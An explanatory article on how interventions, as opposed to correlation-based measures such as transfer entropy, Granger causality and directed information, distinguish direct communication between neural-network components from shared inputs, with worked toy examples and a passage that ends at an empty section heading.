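# Information transfer between components of a neural network: how interventions tell direct communication from shared inputs

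## Why two correlated components need not be communicating

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, through a long series of arithmetic steps. The intermediate results are called activations, and researchers can read them while the network runs. A component is any part of the network whose activation researchers can both read and replace, such as a single artificial neuron, a layer of neurons, or a larger unit. Many claims about how trained networks work involve one component passing information to another. For example, an early component might pick out a person's name in a prompt, and a later one might receive the name and write it into the answer.

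Evidence that one component sends information to another often starts with a correlation between their activations across many inputs. Communication would produce this correlation, but so would two components that each read the same name from the prompt without either affecting the other.

### A network as a causal model

Judea Pearl's theory of causation offers a precise way to separate these cases. It uses structural causal models, which are sets of variables in which a fixed function computes each variable from its direct causes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) explain how a neural network fits this definition. The input is exogenous, meaning that its value comes from outside the model according to a probability distribution. The activations and the output are endogenous, meaning that the model's own functions determine them. These functions consist of the weights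 (the numbers that training has adjusted) and the nonlinear operations between them. In a simple network, each neuron multiplies the previous layer's activations by its weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes a small network as $H_1 = f_1(X)$, $H_2 = f_2(H_1)$, $Y = f_3(H_2)$. Only the input $X$ is random, and it determines every activation. If two activations vary together over a set of inputs, that variation must come from $X$.

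Current large language models are transformers, which have a less obvious wiring. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token's position. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds something to it, which McGrath and colleagues write as

$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l},$$

where $z^l$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a^l$ is the output of that layer's attention heads, and $m^l$ is the output of a small network that works on one position at a time. The stream is therefore a running sum of the original token's vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it.

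Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to average the values. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) gives this average as $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The head then adds a transformed version of the average to the stream.

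Two heads in the same layer run in parallel, so neither can affect the other within that layer. Their activity often correlates anyway, because both read the same stream. If the stream holds the information that the current word is a past-tense verb, for example, both may respond to it. It is harder to tell whether heads in different layers are communicating. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out, so a later head receives both the information the earlier head read and what that head added, in the same vector. The later head may use either or neither, since each head works in a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or many thousands.

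Attention weights do not establish whether two correlated components are communicating, because they show which positions a head draws on, and the vector at a position mixes contributions from many sources. Kadem and Zheng also describe experiments from 2019 in which very different attention patterns gave the same predictions and removing heavily attended tokens often changed little.

### Where correlations come from

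An activation $A$ can correlate with a later activation $B$ because $A$ influences $B$ directly, as an input to the function that computes $B$. $A$ can also influence $B$ through intermediates, as when $A$ changes a component in layer 7 and that component changes $B$ in layer 12. Or the two can have a common cause, in which case they correlate even if $A$ doesn't influence $B$ directly or indirectly. This common cause can be spread across the input. Words in ordinary text predict one another, so a head that reads "Paris" and a head that reads "France" at another position will tend to be active on the same prompts. For such a pair, the shared source has to include the whole input and the statistics of the text it comes from.

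These explanations can hold together, in any proportion, and a small example makes the proportion adjustable. Let the input $W$ be $-1$ or $+1$ with equal chance. A first component copies it, and a second takes a mixture of the copy and the original:

$$A = W, \qquad B = cA + (1-c)W.$$

The number $c$ is the share of $B$ that comes through $A$. At $c = 1$, $B$ depends only on $A$, and at $c = 0$, it depends directly on the input $W$ and not on $A$. In a transformer, $W$ could represent information in the residual stream at an early layer, $A$ a head that copies it, and $B$ a later head with access to both the original and the copy.

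Substituting $A = W$ into the formula for $B$ gives $B = cW + (1-c)W = W$. So $A$ and $B$ are equal on every input the network receives, whatever the value of $c$.

Mutual information puts a number on how closely they agree. It is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(A:B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Only two pairs of values occur in the example, $(-1,-1)$ and $(+1,+1)$, each with probability $\tfrac12$. If the variables were independent, each pair would have probability $\tfrac14$. Each pair therefore contributes $\tfrac12 \log_2 2 = \tfrac12$ bit, and the total is 1 bit for both $c = 1$ and $c = 0$. This is the most that two variables with two equally likely values can share. The formula is also symmetric in $A$ and $B$, so it cannot be used to determine direction.

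If we fit $B$ as a weighted sum of $A$ and $W$, every pair of weights that adds up to one fits perfectly, so more data will not help us choose between them. Copies in real networks are seldom this exact, and the occasional input on which $A$ and $W$ differ gives some evidence about $c$. But such inputs are likely to be unusual in other ways too.

### Setting a variable instead of watching it

What separates the values of $c$ is a situation that never arises by itself, one in which $A$ and $W$ differ. An intervention creates it. Pearl's notation $do(A = a)$ means that someone replaces the function that normally computes $A$ with the constant $a$, leaves all other functions as they were, and lets the later variables respond. The links from $W$ to $A$ are then cut, while those from $A$ to $B$ remain. Over the whole range of inputs, the probability that $B$ takes a value $b$ becomes

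$$P(B = b \mid do(A = a)) = \sum_{w} P(W = w)\; P(B = b \mid A = a,\, W = w),$$

where the last factor comes from the function for $B$ and not from observed frequencies, because some combinations of $a$ and $w$ may never have occurred. In this sum $W$ keeps its usual distribution. When someone merely observes that $A = +1$, by contrast, they also learn that $W = +1$, and they can be certain that $B = +1$. If they set $A$ to $+1$, $W$ is still as likely to be $-1$ as $+1$, and the average value of $B$ is $c$.

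Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, use a starker case, in which two nodes each copy the same random bit. The nodes share 1 bit of mutual information, but setting one has no effect on the other. Their formal measure of information flow, covered in a later section, builds on this difference between mutual information and the effect of an intervention.

An intervention in the sense of the formula concerns a population of inputs. A counterfactual concerns one case: given what happened in this run, what would $B$ have been if $A$ had been different? Its general form in the example is

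$$B_{A=a'}(w) = c\,a' + (1-c)\,w,$$

that is, the value of $B$ for the actual input $w$ once $a'$ has taken the place of $A$. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, divides the reasoning into the steps of abduction, action and prediction. Suppose that $B = +1$ in some run. Abduction works back from the observation to the input, which must have been $W = +1$. The action sets $A$ to $-1$. Prediction then runs the functions forward and arrives at $B = -c + (1-c) = 1 - 2c$. With a real network the abduction is usually trivial, because the researcher has the prompt on file and can run it again.

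If we set $A$ to $-W$ and leave $W$ unchanged, the same calculation gives $B = (1-2c)W$ for either input. The table compares observation with this experiment.

| $c$ | Function for $B$ | $B$ on every observed input | $B$ after setting $A$ to $-W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $W$ | $W$ | $W$ |
| 1/4 | $\tfrac14 A + \tfrac34 W$ | $W$ | $\tfrac12 W$ |
| 1/2 | $\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 W$ | $W$ | 0 |
| 1 | $A$ | $W$ | $-W$ |

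A single run is enough to recover $c$, but it does not show the route by which $A$ affects $B$. If $A$ reached $B$ only through an intermediate $M = A$, with $B = cM + (1-c)W$, the last column would be the same. Distinguishing the two designs would require also holding $M$ at its original value.

$W$ must stay fixed while $A$ changes. Bleher's own method, also called a counterfactual, instead alters the input gradually until a chosen group of neurons goes quiet, then checks which other neurons have changed. Altering the input is reasonable, since activations that no input could produce may distort the computation under study. In the running example, though, it moves $W$, $A$ and $B$ together, so it still does not reveal $c$. Bleher's results from a small hand-built network, which sorts points in the plane into four quadrants, fit this reading. The links that appeared most readily ran in both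 directions between first-layer neurons and a later one, but the network runs only forwards, so the later neuron cannot have sent anything back. Such links identify neurons that take part in representing the same thing, and are not evidence that one sent information to the other.

### Why the known wiring does not settle the matter

In a network with three variables, we can read $c$ directly instead of inferring it by experiment, because it is one of the trained weights. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the causal model of a neural network is known "with complete certainty", down to individual parameters, which is almost never true in other sciences. In larger networks, however, relying on the weights alone runs into several difficulties.

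Almost every component in a neural network connects to almost every later one. Bleher remarks that interventions on single neurons reveal a causal link to all neurons downstream and so just reproduce the architecture. Since some change in $A$ could nearly always affect $B$, it is more useful to ask whether $A$ affects $B$ on the inputs of interest. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, count 5,022,103 connections in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer when it reads a text of 100 tokens. In ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, they found that keeping about one connection in a thousand and deleting the rest was enough to recover the most likely next token. Keeping about one in a hundred recovered 40 to 60 per cent of the probability in the full prediction. They chose connections by the size of the vector each one carries, without intervening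 on them one at a time. A small set is therefore enough for the main prediction, but some of the deleted connections may still have carried information.

The size of the weight between two components is not a reliable guide to whether they communicate, either. Multiplying the weights with which one transformer layer writes to the residual stream by those with which a later layer reads from it gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, computed these for a one-layer transformer, using learned units called features in place of its neurons, and found some that make no sense as messages. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the next token, a continuation that never occurs in the training text. Other contributions outweigh it, and its effect on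 the predictions is around a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from the same token. Such weights arise because the stream must carry many more connections than it has dimensions. Removing the 70 per cent of virtual weights with the least effect increased the model's prediction loss by only 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

Weights still provide some evidence. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, Turner, Wu and Batson found that the largest weights were sensible and helpful. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports a feature with two strong incoming connections that appeared both in the weights and in a circuit traced on a prompt. However, the traced circuit also had connections specific to that prompt. The paper also describes tokens that looked like strong inputs to a feature based on the weights but did not activate it when the model processed them.

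Part of the reason is that a weight only sets how much each unit of the source's activation contributes to the target. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) defines the strength of a connection on a given prompt as the source's activation times the virtual weight, so a source that is inactive on that prompt contributes nothing, however large the weight. This product is exact only because the method freezes the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps at their values on that prompt.

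When the nonlinear steps are not held fixed, the same weight can transmit a change on one input but not on another. Suppose the receiver is $B = \text{ReLU}(A + 2W)$, where the weight on $A$ is always 1, and again $A = W$. When $W = +1$, flipping $A$ from $+1$ to $-1$ lowers $B$ from 3 to 1. When $W = -1$, flipping $A$ from $-1$ to $+1$ changes the sum from $-3$ to $-1$, so $B$ stays at zero. Intermediates can also cancel a variable's direct effect. McGrath and colleagues give a toy model in which a variable adds its value to the output and an intermediate that takes the variable as input adds the negative of that value. Changing the variable has no effect on the output, even though both connections are real and strong.

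In a deep network, a change in $A$ spreads along an enormous number of routes, and the effect of each nonlinear step depends on what arrives by the other routes. The weights determine the final effect, but the general way to calculate it is to carry out the intervention by replacing the value of $A$, keeping the input the same, and recomputing everything downstream. Path patching, for example, does this for a chosen connection in a transformer, so that the altered value reaches only one receiver.

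## Measures based on prediction, and how shared inputs defeat them

Researchers who study economies or brains can seldom change one variable and run the system again, so they work from recordings made over time. Several measures use the time order of these recordings to assign a direction to a correlation. They compare how well the next value of one series can be predicted with and without the past values of another. The same measures apply to a neural network if its layers are treated as time steps.

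### Three measures of prediction

Granger causality comes from econometrics. To test whether a series $A$ Granger-causes a series $B$, an analyst fits two models of the next value of $B$. The restricted model uses the past of $B$ and of any other recorded series, and the full model adds the past of $A$. If the full model has the smaller error, $A$ Granger-causes $B$. The models are usually linear regressions, and one common measure of the effect is the relative increase in error variance when the analyst leaves $A$ out. *Directed Information*, a survey by Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), points out that whether $A$ Granger-causes $B$ depends on which series are recorded.

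Transfer entropy makes the same comparison without assuming a linear model. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), wanted to replace time-delayed mutual information, which compares $A$ now with $B$ a little later. His objection was that it cannot separate information that two systems exchange from information they share through a common history or a common input. Transfer entropy therefore takes the past of $B$ into account first:

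$$T_{A\to B} = \sum p\big(b_{t+1}, b_t^{(k)}, a_t^{(l)}\big)\,\log_2 \frac{p\big(b_{t+1} \mid b_t^{(k)}, a_t^{(l)}\big)}{p\big(b_{t+1} \mid b_t^{(k)}\big)}.$$

Here $b_t^{(k)}$ is the last $k$ values of $B$ up to time $t$, and $a_t^{(l)}$ is the last $l$ values of $A$. The sum is the number of bits by which the past of $A$ reduces uncertainty about the next value of $B$ once the past of $B$ is known.

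Schreiber tested transfer entropy on a row of chaotic units, each receiving input only from the neighbour on one side. For one type of unit with weak coupling, time-delayed mutual information was zero, while transfer entropy was positive in the direction of the coupling and zero in the other. With another type, at a coupling strength of about 0.18, the row settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Mutual information was then 1 bit and transfer entropy was zero, which Schreiber considers correct because the units no longer produce or exchange information. But each unit still took about 18 per cent of its input from its neighbour, so changing the neighbour's value would in general have changed the unit's next value.

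*Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009) shows that the two measures differ only by a factor of 2 for jointly Gaussian variables, if Granger causality is defined as the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances.

James Massey introduced directed information in 1990, building on work by Hans Marko, to study communication channels with feedback, in which the sender sees what has arrived and can adjust what it sends next. For two sequences of length $n$,

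$$I(A^n \to B^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A^i : B_i \mid B^{i-1}),$$

where $A^i$ means the first $i$ values of $A$. Each term is a conditional mutual information, the number of bits that $A^i$ provides about $B_i$ to someone who knows the earlier values of $B$. Because $A^i$ includes the present value of $A$, directed information equals a sum of transfer entropies plus terms for dependence within the same time step. Massey also showed that the mutual information between the two sequences splits exactly into a forward part, $I(A^n \to B^n)$, and a backward part from the past of $B$ to $A$.

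### How an early common input produces a false transfer

Suppose that $W_t$ is a fresh coin toss at every step, $-1$ or $+1$ with equal chance, and that nobody records it. One unit copies it at once and another copies it a step later:

$$A_t = W_t, \qquad B_t = W_{t-1}.$$

Neither unit affects the other. The past of $B$ consists of $W_{t-2}$, $W_{t-3}$ and so on, which are independent of $W_{t-1}$, so it leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about $B_t$. The past of $A$ includes $A_{t-1} = W_{t-1}$, which equals $B_t$. The two pasts together therefore determine $B_t$, and the transfer entropy from $A$ to $B$ is 1 bit, the most that a series with two values allows. The transfer entropy from $B$ to $A$ is zero, because $A_t$ is a new toss that appears in neither past.

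The result looks like strong, one-way communication from $A$ to $B$. A real wire with a delay of one step, $B_t = A_{t-1}$, would produce exactly the same recordings, so a longer recording would not help distinguish a wire from a shared input. Directed information has the same problem. Tsur and colleagues illustrate the measure with a pair of sequences in which one runs a step ahead of the other. Over $n$ steps, they obtain $n-1$ bits from the leading sequence to the other and none in return, and call this a one-way causal flow. That description is correct if the leading sequence drives the other, but not if both copy $W$.

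Two transformer heads that read the same name from the residual stream, one in layer 5 and the other in layer 9, would fit this pattern. Schreiber mentions the possibility of a shared input in his last example, the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea. Transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath than from breath to heart over a wide range of scales, but he adds that both signals could be responding to an external trigger.

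### Conditioning on the common cause

If $W$ was recorded, the standard remedy is to condition on it in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula. In the coin example, $W_{t-1}$ already determines $B_t$, so $A$ adds no information about $B_t$ and the false transfer disappears. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) examines this remedy in networks of Gaussian variables. In tree-shaped networks, where signals spread from a root along separate branches, transfer entropy without suitable conditioning produced many false links. The conditioned version, called causation entropy, was positive only for direct links.

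Conditioning on the common causes requires a record of all of them, and $A$ must vary in some way that they do not determine. Suppose that $A$ copies $W$ but makes an error with probability $q$, and that $B$ copies $A$ perfectly. Once $W$ is known, the only remaining uncertainty about $A$ is whether it made an error. The conditional mutual information between $A$ and $B$ is then 0.469 bits for $q = 0.1$, 0.081 bits for $q = 0.01$, and zero for $q = 0$, even though $B$ copies $A$ perfectly in all three cases. If $B$ copied $W$ instead, the result would be zero for every $q$. Conditioning can therefore distinguish a direct connection from a shared input, but the evidence comes entirely from the errors in $A$.

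Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, derive a formula for this loss in linear systems. In their simplest case, the source $A$ influences the receiver $B$, but $B$ does not influence $A$:

$$B_{t+1} = rB_t + sA_t + \text{noise}.$$

They define the response of $B$ as $F^{\text{op}} = s^2\,\text{var}(A)/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This compares the effect of a typical fluctuation in $A$ with the background noise in $B$. The Granger measure is

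$$F^{\text{GC}} = F^{\text{op}}\,(1-\rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $A_t$ and $B_t$. When the analyst leaves $A$ out, the restricted model compensates by giving more weight to the past of $B$, so it loses only the part of $A$ that $B$ could not predict. At $\rho = 0.9$, the Granger measure is 19 per cent of the response, and at $\rho = 0.99$ it is 2 per cent. Dividing by $1-\rho^2$ would recover the response, but it also magnifies any error in the estimate of $\rho$, and the correction breaks down as $\rho$ approaches 1.

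In this linear setting, conditioning on more variables can only lower the measure further. For example, in a chain of eight cells that pass disturbances downstream, the Granger measure from the first cell to the fourth was 36.6 per cent below the response at the time of its peak, because the other cells held delayed copies of the source.

### Recordings from brains

Neuroscientists use these measures to infer connections between neurons and to follow information between brain areas, as the survey by Tsur and colleagues describes. But electrodes record from only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a brain, and scanners average over very large numbers of them. If unrecorded neurons sent the same signal to two recorded ones with different delays, they would reproduce the coin example, and no analysis of the two recordings alone could rule out this shared input.

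Conditioning on every recorded region does not remove these hidden inputs, and it can hide real connections. Cattafesta and colleagues applied their formula to functional magnetic resonance imaging scans of 10 people at rest, with each brain divided into 80 regions. These scans track blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The Granger measure was 39.4 per cent below the response when they conditioned only on the receiving region, and 73.0 per cent below when they also conditioned on all the others.

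These percentages compare two quantities from one linear model that the researchers fitted to the scans, so they are not error rates against known connections. If an unrecorded input reaches one region before another, the fitted model may contain a connection between them that the brain lacks, in which case $F^{\text{op}}$ will also be wrong. Stimulating one region and measuring the others would provide an independent check.

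### Why conditioning fails in a deterministic network

A trained network has no hidden inputs of this kind, since researchers can record the whole prompt and every activation. However, the second requirement now fails. In the running example, $A = W$ and $B = cA + (1-c)W$, where $c$ is the share of $B$ that comes through $A$. Write $H(B \mid W)$ for the uncertainty about $B$, in bits, that remains for someone who knows $W$. Then

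$$I(A:B \mid W) = H(B \mid W) - H(B \mid A, W) = 0 - 0 = 0.$$

Once $W$ is known, $B$ is certain, so learning $A$ adds no information about $B$. The conditional mutual information is therefore zero for every $c$, including $c = 1$, where $B$ depends only on $A$. Without conditioning, the mutual information was 1 bit for every $c$.

More generally, $I(A:B \mid W)$ cannot exceed $H(A \mid W)$, the uncertainty about $A$ that remains once $W$ is known. In a network without random noise, the full prompt fixes every activation, so conditioning on the prompt gives zero for every pair of components, whether or not one affects the other. Conditioning on the residual stream at all positions just before a head also gives zero for any pair that includes that head, because the stream determines the head's output.

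One could condition on less, such as whether the prompt contains a name. The activations would then still vary, but because of other properties of the prompt, which both components may also depend on. Adding random noise to $A$ would give it some variation of its own, but that is already an intervention.

The difficulty does not apply to the tokens a language model generates. Tsur and colleagues mention a proposal to use directed information to measure how the context influences these tokens. Models usually choose each token at random from a predicted distribution, so the token is uncertain even when the prompt is fixed. Activations within a single pass through the network have no such randomness.

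### Prediction and effect in a cellular automaton

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, argue that prediction (how much knowing the source helps to predict the destination) is different from influence (how much changing the source would change the destination). They compare the two in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update together by a fixed rule. Under their rule, number 54, a cell flips if at least one of its two neighbours is 1 and otherwise stays the same. The row develops a regular background that repeats every four steps, and patterns called gliders travel across it.

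They measure influence with Ay and Polani's information flow, which is calculated by intervening to set the source's value. The table gives their averages for the effect of a cell on its neighbour to the right.

| Measure | Variables taken into account | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | Destination's last 16 states | 0.080 |
| Transfer entropy | Destination's last 16 states and its other neighbour | 0.193 |
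| Transfer entropy | Destination's last state and its other neighbour | 0.521 |
| Information flow | Destination's last state and its other neighbour, both set by intervention | 0.523 |

The differences are clearest in the regular background, where a cell's last 16 states predict its next one almost perfectly, so transfer entropy is close to zero. But changing a neighbour would still change the cell's next state, and information flow is about as high in the background as in the gliders. Transfer entropy is high in the gliders, which interrupt the regular pattern. Lizier and Prokopenko reserve the term "information transfer" for the predictive quantity because people who study these automata generally think of gliders as the carriers of information. Communication from one component of a neural network to another, in the sense that changing the first would change the second, is what they call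 causal effect.

The values 0.521 and 0.523 match closely even though the automaton is as deterministic as a neural network. Conditioning works here because the two other cells do not determine the source cell. All combinations of the three cells occur somewhere in the row, so the observed frequencies are enough to recover the rule.

A cell two places away cannot affect the destination in a single step, but transfer entropy from it showed a pattern fairly similar to that from the adjacent cell, because the two cells correlate. Conditioning on the nearer cells correctly reduced this transfer entropy to zero. Information flow was also zero, but calculating it required the rule itself, because some of the necessary combinations of cells never occurred.

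Conditioning can also give the wrong answer when some combinations of causes are missing from the data. For example, a short circuit starts a fire only if something flammable is nearby, and an overturned stove can start one too. If every recorded fire that involved a short circuit also involved another trigger, transfer entropy cannot show that the short circuit matters.

### When two sources jointly determine a third

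James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows*, object to transfer entropy even as a measure of where information comes from. Their examples use the exclusive-or operation, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. In the first, $A_t$ is a fresh random bit, and

$$B_t = A_{t-1} \oplus B_{t-1}.$$

Neither the past of $A$ nor the past of $B$ helps predict $B_t$ on its own, but the two together determine it. James and colleagues therefore conclude that the 1 bit of transfer entropy from $A$ to $B$ can't be attributed to either series alone, even though it seems to mean that all the information in $B_t$ comes from $A$.

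In the second example, $A$ and $B$ are series of random bits, and a third series is $C_t = A_{t-1} \oplus B_{t-1}$. The transfer entropy from either source to $C$ is zero, even though $C$ depends only on $A$ and $B$. Conditioning on the other source raises each transfer entropy to 1 bit, so the two add up to 2 bits, although $C_t$ can hold only 1.

They trace the problem to a common misreading of conditional mutual information as what is left after subtracting the influence of the conditioned variable. Partial information decomposition, a framework for dividing up what two sources provide about a target, makes the error visible. It distinguishes redundant information $R$, which either source provides, unique information $U_A$ and $U_W$, which only one provides, and synergistic information $S$, which requires both. For sources $A$ and $W$ and target $B$,

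$$I(A:B) = R + U_A, \qquad I(A:B \mid W) = U_A + S.$$

Conditioning removes the redundant part but adds the synergistic part. In the running example, the information is 1 bit before conditioning and zero after. All the parts are non-negative, so $U_A$ and $S$ must be zero and $R$ must be 1 bit, again for every $c$. James and colleagues suggest the unique information as a possible measure of flow, but separating it out does not help here.

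Their argument depends on strictly defining flow as information whose cause lies solely in the source's past. The exclusive-or examples are simple when judged by intervention, because flipping $A_{t-1}$ always flips the result. They conjecture, but do not prove, that directed information and Ay and Polani's measure share the flaw they found in transfer entropy.

### Directed information as the gap between watching and setting

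Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, connects directed information with interventions by generalising it to any causal model without loops. In his definition, it is the average difference between what one expects of $B$ after observing $A$ and what one expects after setting $A$:

$$I(B \to A) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(b \mid a)}{p(b \mid do(A=a))}.$$

The arrow points from $B$ to $A$ because the quantity captures dependence that does not come from the influence of $A$ on $B$. If it is zero, observing $A$ and setting $A$ lead to the same distribution of $B$, so no experiment is necessary. A positive value does not mean that $B$ influences $A$. Raginsky finds that when two variables are related only through a common cause, the directed information in each direction equals their mutual information.

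In the running example, observing $A = +1$ makes $B = +1$ certain. Setting $A$ to $+1$ makes $B = +1$ certain if $c = 1$, but gives it probability $\tfrac12$ for any smaller $c$. The gap is therefore zero at $c = 1$ and 1 bit for any smaller $c$, so it shows whether $A$ is the only route to $B$, but not how much of $B$ comes through $A$. Raginsky also writes that $A$ has no causal effect if the directed information equals the mutual information. The example contradicts this at $c = \tfrac12$, where both are 1 bit but setting $A$ to $+1$ instead of $-1$ raises the average of $B$ by 1.

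Tsur and colleagues restate the result for two time series. The difference between observing the whole of $A$ and setting it is exactly the directed information from the past of $B$ to $A$, which is the feedback. Without feedback, observing $A$ would be as good as setting it. The result holds only if the causal model includes every common cause. The coin example has no feedback from $B$ to $A$, so applying the formula to the two recorded series would wrongly imply that setting $A$ controls $B$.

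When the common causes are recorded, Raginsky's version of Pearl's back-door criterion gives the condition for calculating the effect of an intervention from observations alone. Let $Z$ be a set of variables that $A$ does not affect. The earlier formula for $P(B = b \mid do(A=a))$, with $W$ replaced by $Z$ and the function for $B$ replaced by observed probabilities, is correct exactly when the directed information from $B$ to $A$, conditional on $Z$, is zero. In the running example, $Z = W$ satisfies this condition for every $c$, because observing and setting $A$ agree whenever $A$ and $W$ have the same value, as they always do in the data. But the sum also includes cases in which $A$ and $W$ differ, and only an intervention can produce those.

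## Information flow defined by intervention

Raginsky's version of the back-door criterion specifies when observations can replace an experiment, whereas Ay and Polani define information flow in terms of the experiment. Their measure has the form of mutual information and is also in bits, but it uses the probabilities that result from setting the sender. The experimenter can set other variables at the same time to measure the flow along some routes and exclude others.

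Ay and Polani compare the problem to tracing a river, where hydrologists add dye to the water and look for it downstream. In a network, random noise could serve as the dye, since any later variable that shares information with the noise must have received it from the place where the noise was added. However, information flows do not add up as water flows do, so the path of a little noise need not show how much information the undisturbed network carries. Ay and Polani therefore calculate the flow from the functions that make up the network.

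### Causal independence and the formula for flow

Let $A$, $B$ and $S$ be separate sets of variables. $A$ is the sender, $B$ is the receiver, and $S$ contains whatever else the experimenter sets, or "imposes". $B$ is causally independent of $A$, imposing $S$, if for all values $a$, $s$ and $b$

$$p(b \mid do(a,s)) = \sum_{a'} p(a' \mid do(s))\; p(b \mid do(a',s)),$$

where $do(a,s)$ is short for $do(A=a, S=s)$. The left side is the distribution of $B$ after someone sets both $A$ and $S$. The right side averages such distributions over the values that $A$ would take by itself once $S$ is set. This average does not depend on $a$, so the two sides can agree for every $a$ only if the choice of $a$ makes no difference to $B$. The condition also covers combinations of $a$ and $s$ that never occur in the data. And it has a direction: $B$ can be causally independent of $A$ even though $A$ depends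 on $B$.

Information flow measures how far a model departs from this equality:

$$\text{Flow}(A \to B \mid do(S)) = \sum_{s} p(s) \sum_{a} p(a \mid do(s)) \sum_{b} p(b \mid do(a,s))\, \log_2 \frac{p(b \mid do(a,s))}{\sum_{a'} p(a' \mid do(s))\, p(b \mid do(a',s))}.$$

To measure this experimentally, we would draw $s$ from the usual distribution of $S$ and set $S$ to $s$. We would then draw $a$ from the distribution that $A$ now has, set $A$ to $a$, and record $B$. For each $s$, the flow is the mutual information between the values we set for $A$ and the resulting values of $B$.

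If $S$ is empty, every other variable can respond, and the flow measures the total effect of $A$ on $B$. If $S$ contains every variable except $A$ and $B$, no intermediate variable can respond, and Ay and Polani take the flow to measure the direct effect.

### Zero flow and missing paths

Their main theorem is that every directed path from $A$ to $B$ goes through $S$ if and only if, in every model with the same wiring, $B$ is causally independent of $A$, imposing $S$.

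If all directed paths from $A$ to $B$ go through $S$, setting $S$ cuts $A$ off from $B$, so the flow is zero. Conversely, suppose that some path avoids $S$. Let each variable on that path copy the one before it, and let all other variables be coin tosses. Setting $A$ then determines a variable in $B$, and the flow is 1 bit. So the flow is zero in all models with a given wiring exactly when no directed path from $A$ to $B$ avoids $S$. A positive flow in any one model therefore proves that such a path exists, whereas positive mutual information does not.

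Zero flow in a single model does not prove that the path is missing, because the effects of two routes may cancel. Trained networks are so densely connected that the theorem rules out little, so the evidence has to come from the size of the flow.

### Flow in a network of four variables

Ay and Polani work through several examples on a diamond-shaped network. $W$ is a fair random bit, $X$ and $Y$ each copy it, and $Z$ is their exclusive-or, $X \oplus Y$. The copies always agree, so $Z$ is always 0.

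| Pair | Other variable taken into account | Mutual information (bits) | Information flow (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ and $Y$ | none | 1 | 0 |
| $X$ and $Y$ | $W$ | 0 | 0 |
| $W$ and $Z$ | $Y$ | 0 | 1 |

We take a variable into account by conditioning on it when we compute mutual information, and by imposing its value when we compute flow. The first row is the example of two copied bits from the first section. $W$ and $Z$ share no information because $Z$ never varies. If we fix $Y$ at 0, however, $X$ still copies $W$, so $Z$ equals $W$. If we fix $Y$ at 1, $Z$ is the opposite of $W$. In both cases $W$ determines $Z$, so the flow is 1 bit.

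Without imposing $Y$, the flow from $W$ to $Z$ would be zero, because setting $W$ changes both copies together. Imposing a variable can thus reveal a flow that was absent, but it can also reduce a flow. Suppose a sender holds two independent fair bits and sends one directly to the receiver and the other through an intermediate. The total flow is 2 bits, and imposing the intermediate reduces it to 1.

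Now let $Z$ copy $X$. Anyone who knows $Y$ also knows $X$ and $Z$, so the conditional mutual information between $X$ and $Z$ given $Y$ is zero. But setting $Y$ does not affect $X$, which remains a fair bit that $Z$ copies, so the flow from $X$ to $Z$, imposing $Y$, is 1 bit.

In a variation on this case, $Z$ copies $X$ if $X = Y$ and is a coin toss otherwise. Since $X$ and $Y$ never differ by themselves, all observed probabilities stay the same. To find the flow, fix $Y = 0$. Setting $X = 0$ makes $Z = 0$ certain, and setting $X = 1$ gives $Z$ either value with probability $\tfrac12$. Averaged over the two settings, $Z$ is 0 with probability $\tfrac34$ and 1 with probability $\tfrac14$. The flow is then

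$$\tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1}{3/4} + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1/2}{3/4} + \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/4}\right) = \tfrac34 \log_2 \tfrac43 \approx 0.31 \text{ bits}.$$

By symmetry, $Y = 1$ gives the same value. The flow is less than 1 bit because $Y$ partly determines whether $X$ can control $Z$.

Ay and Polani also consider two units that start in opposite states and at every step copy each other's last state. Each unit alternates between 0 and 1, as it would if it inverted its own last state instead. Transfer entropy is zero in both cases. Ay and Polani obtain an information flow of 1 bit between the units when they copy each other and zero when each inverts its own state.

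### When imposing a variable also fixes the sender

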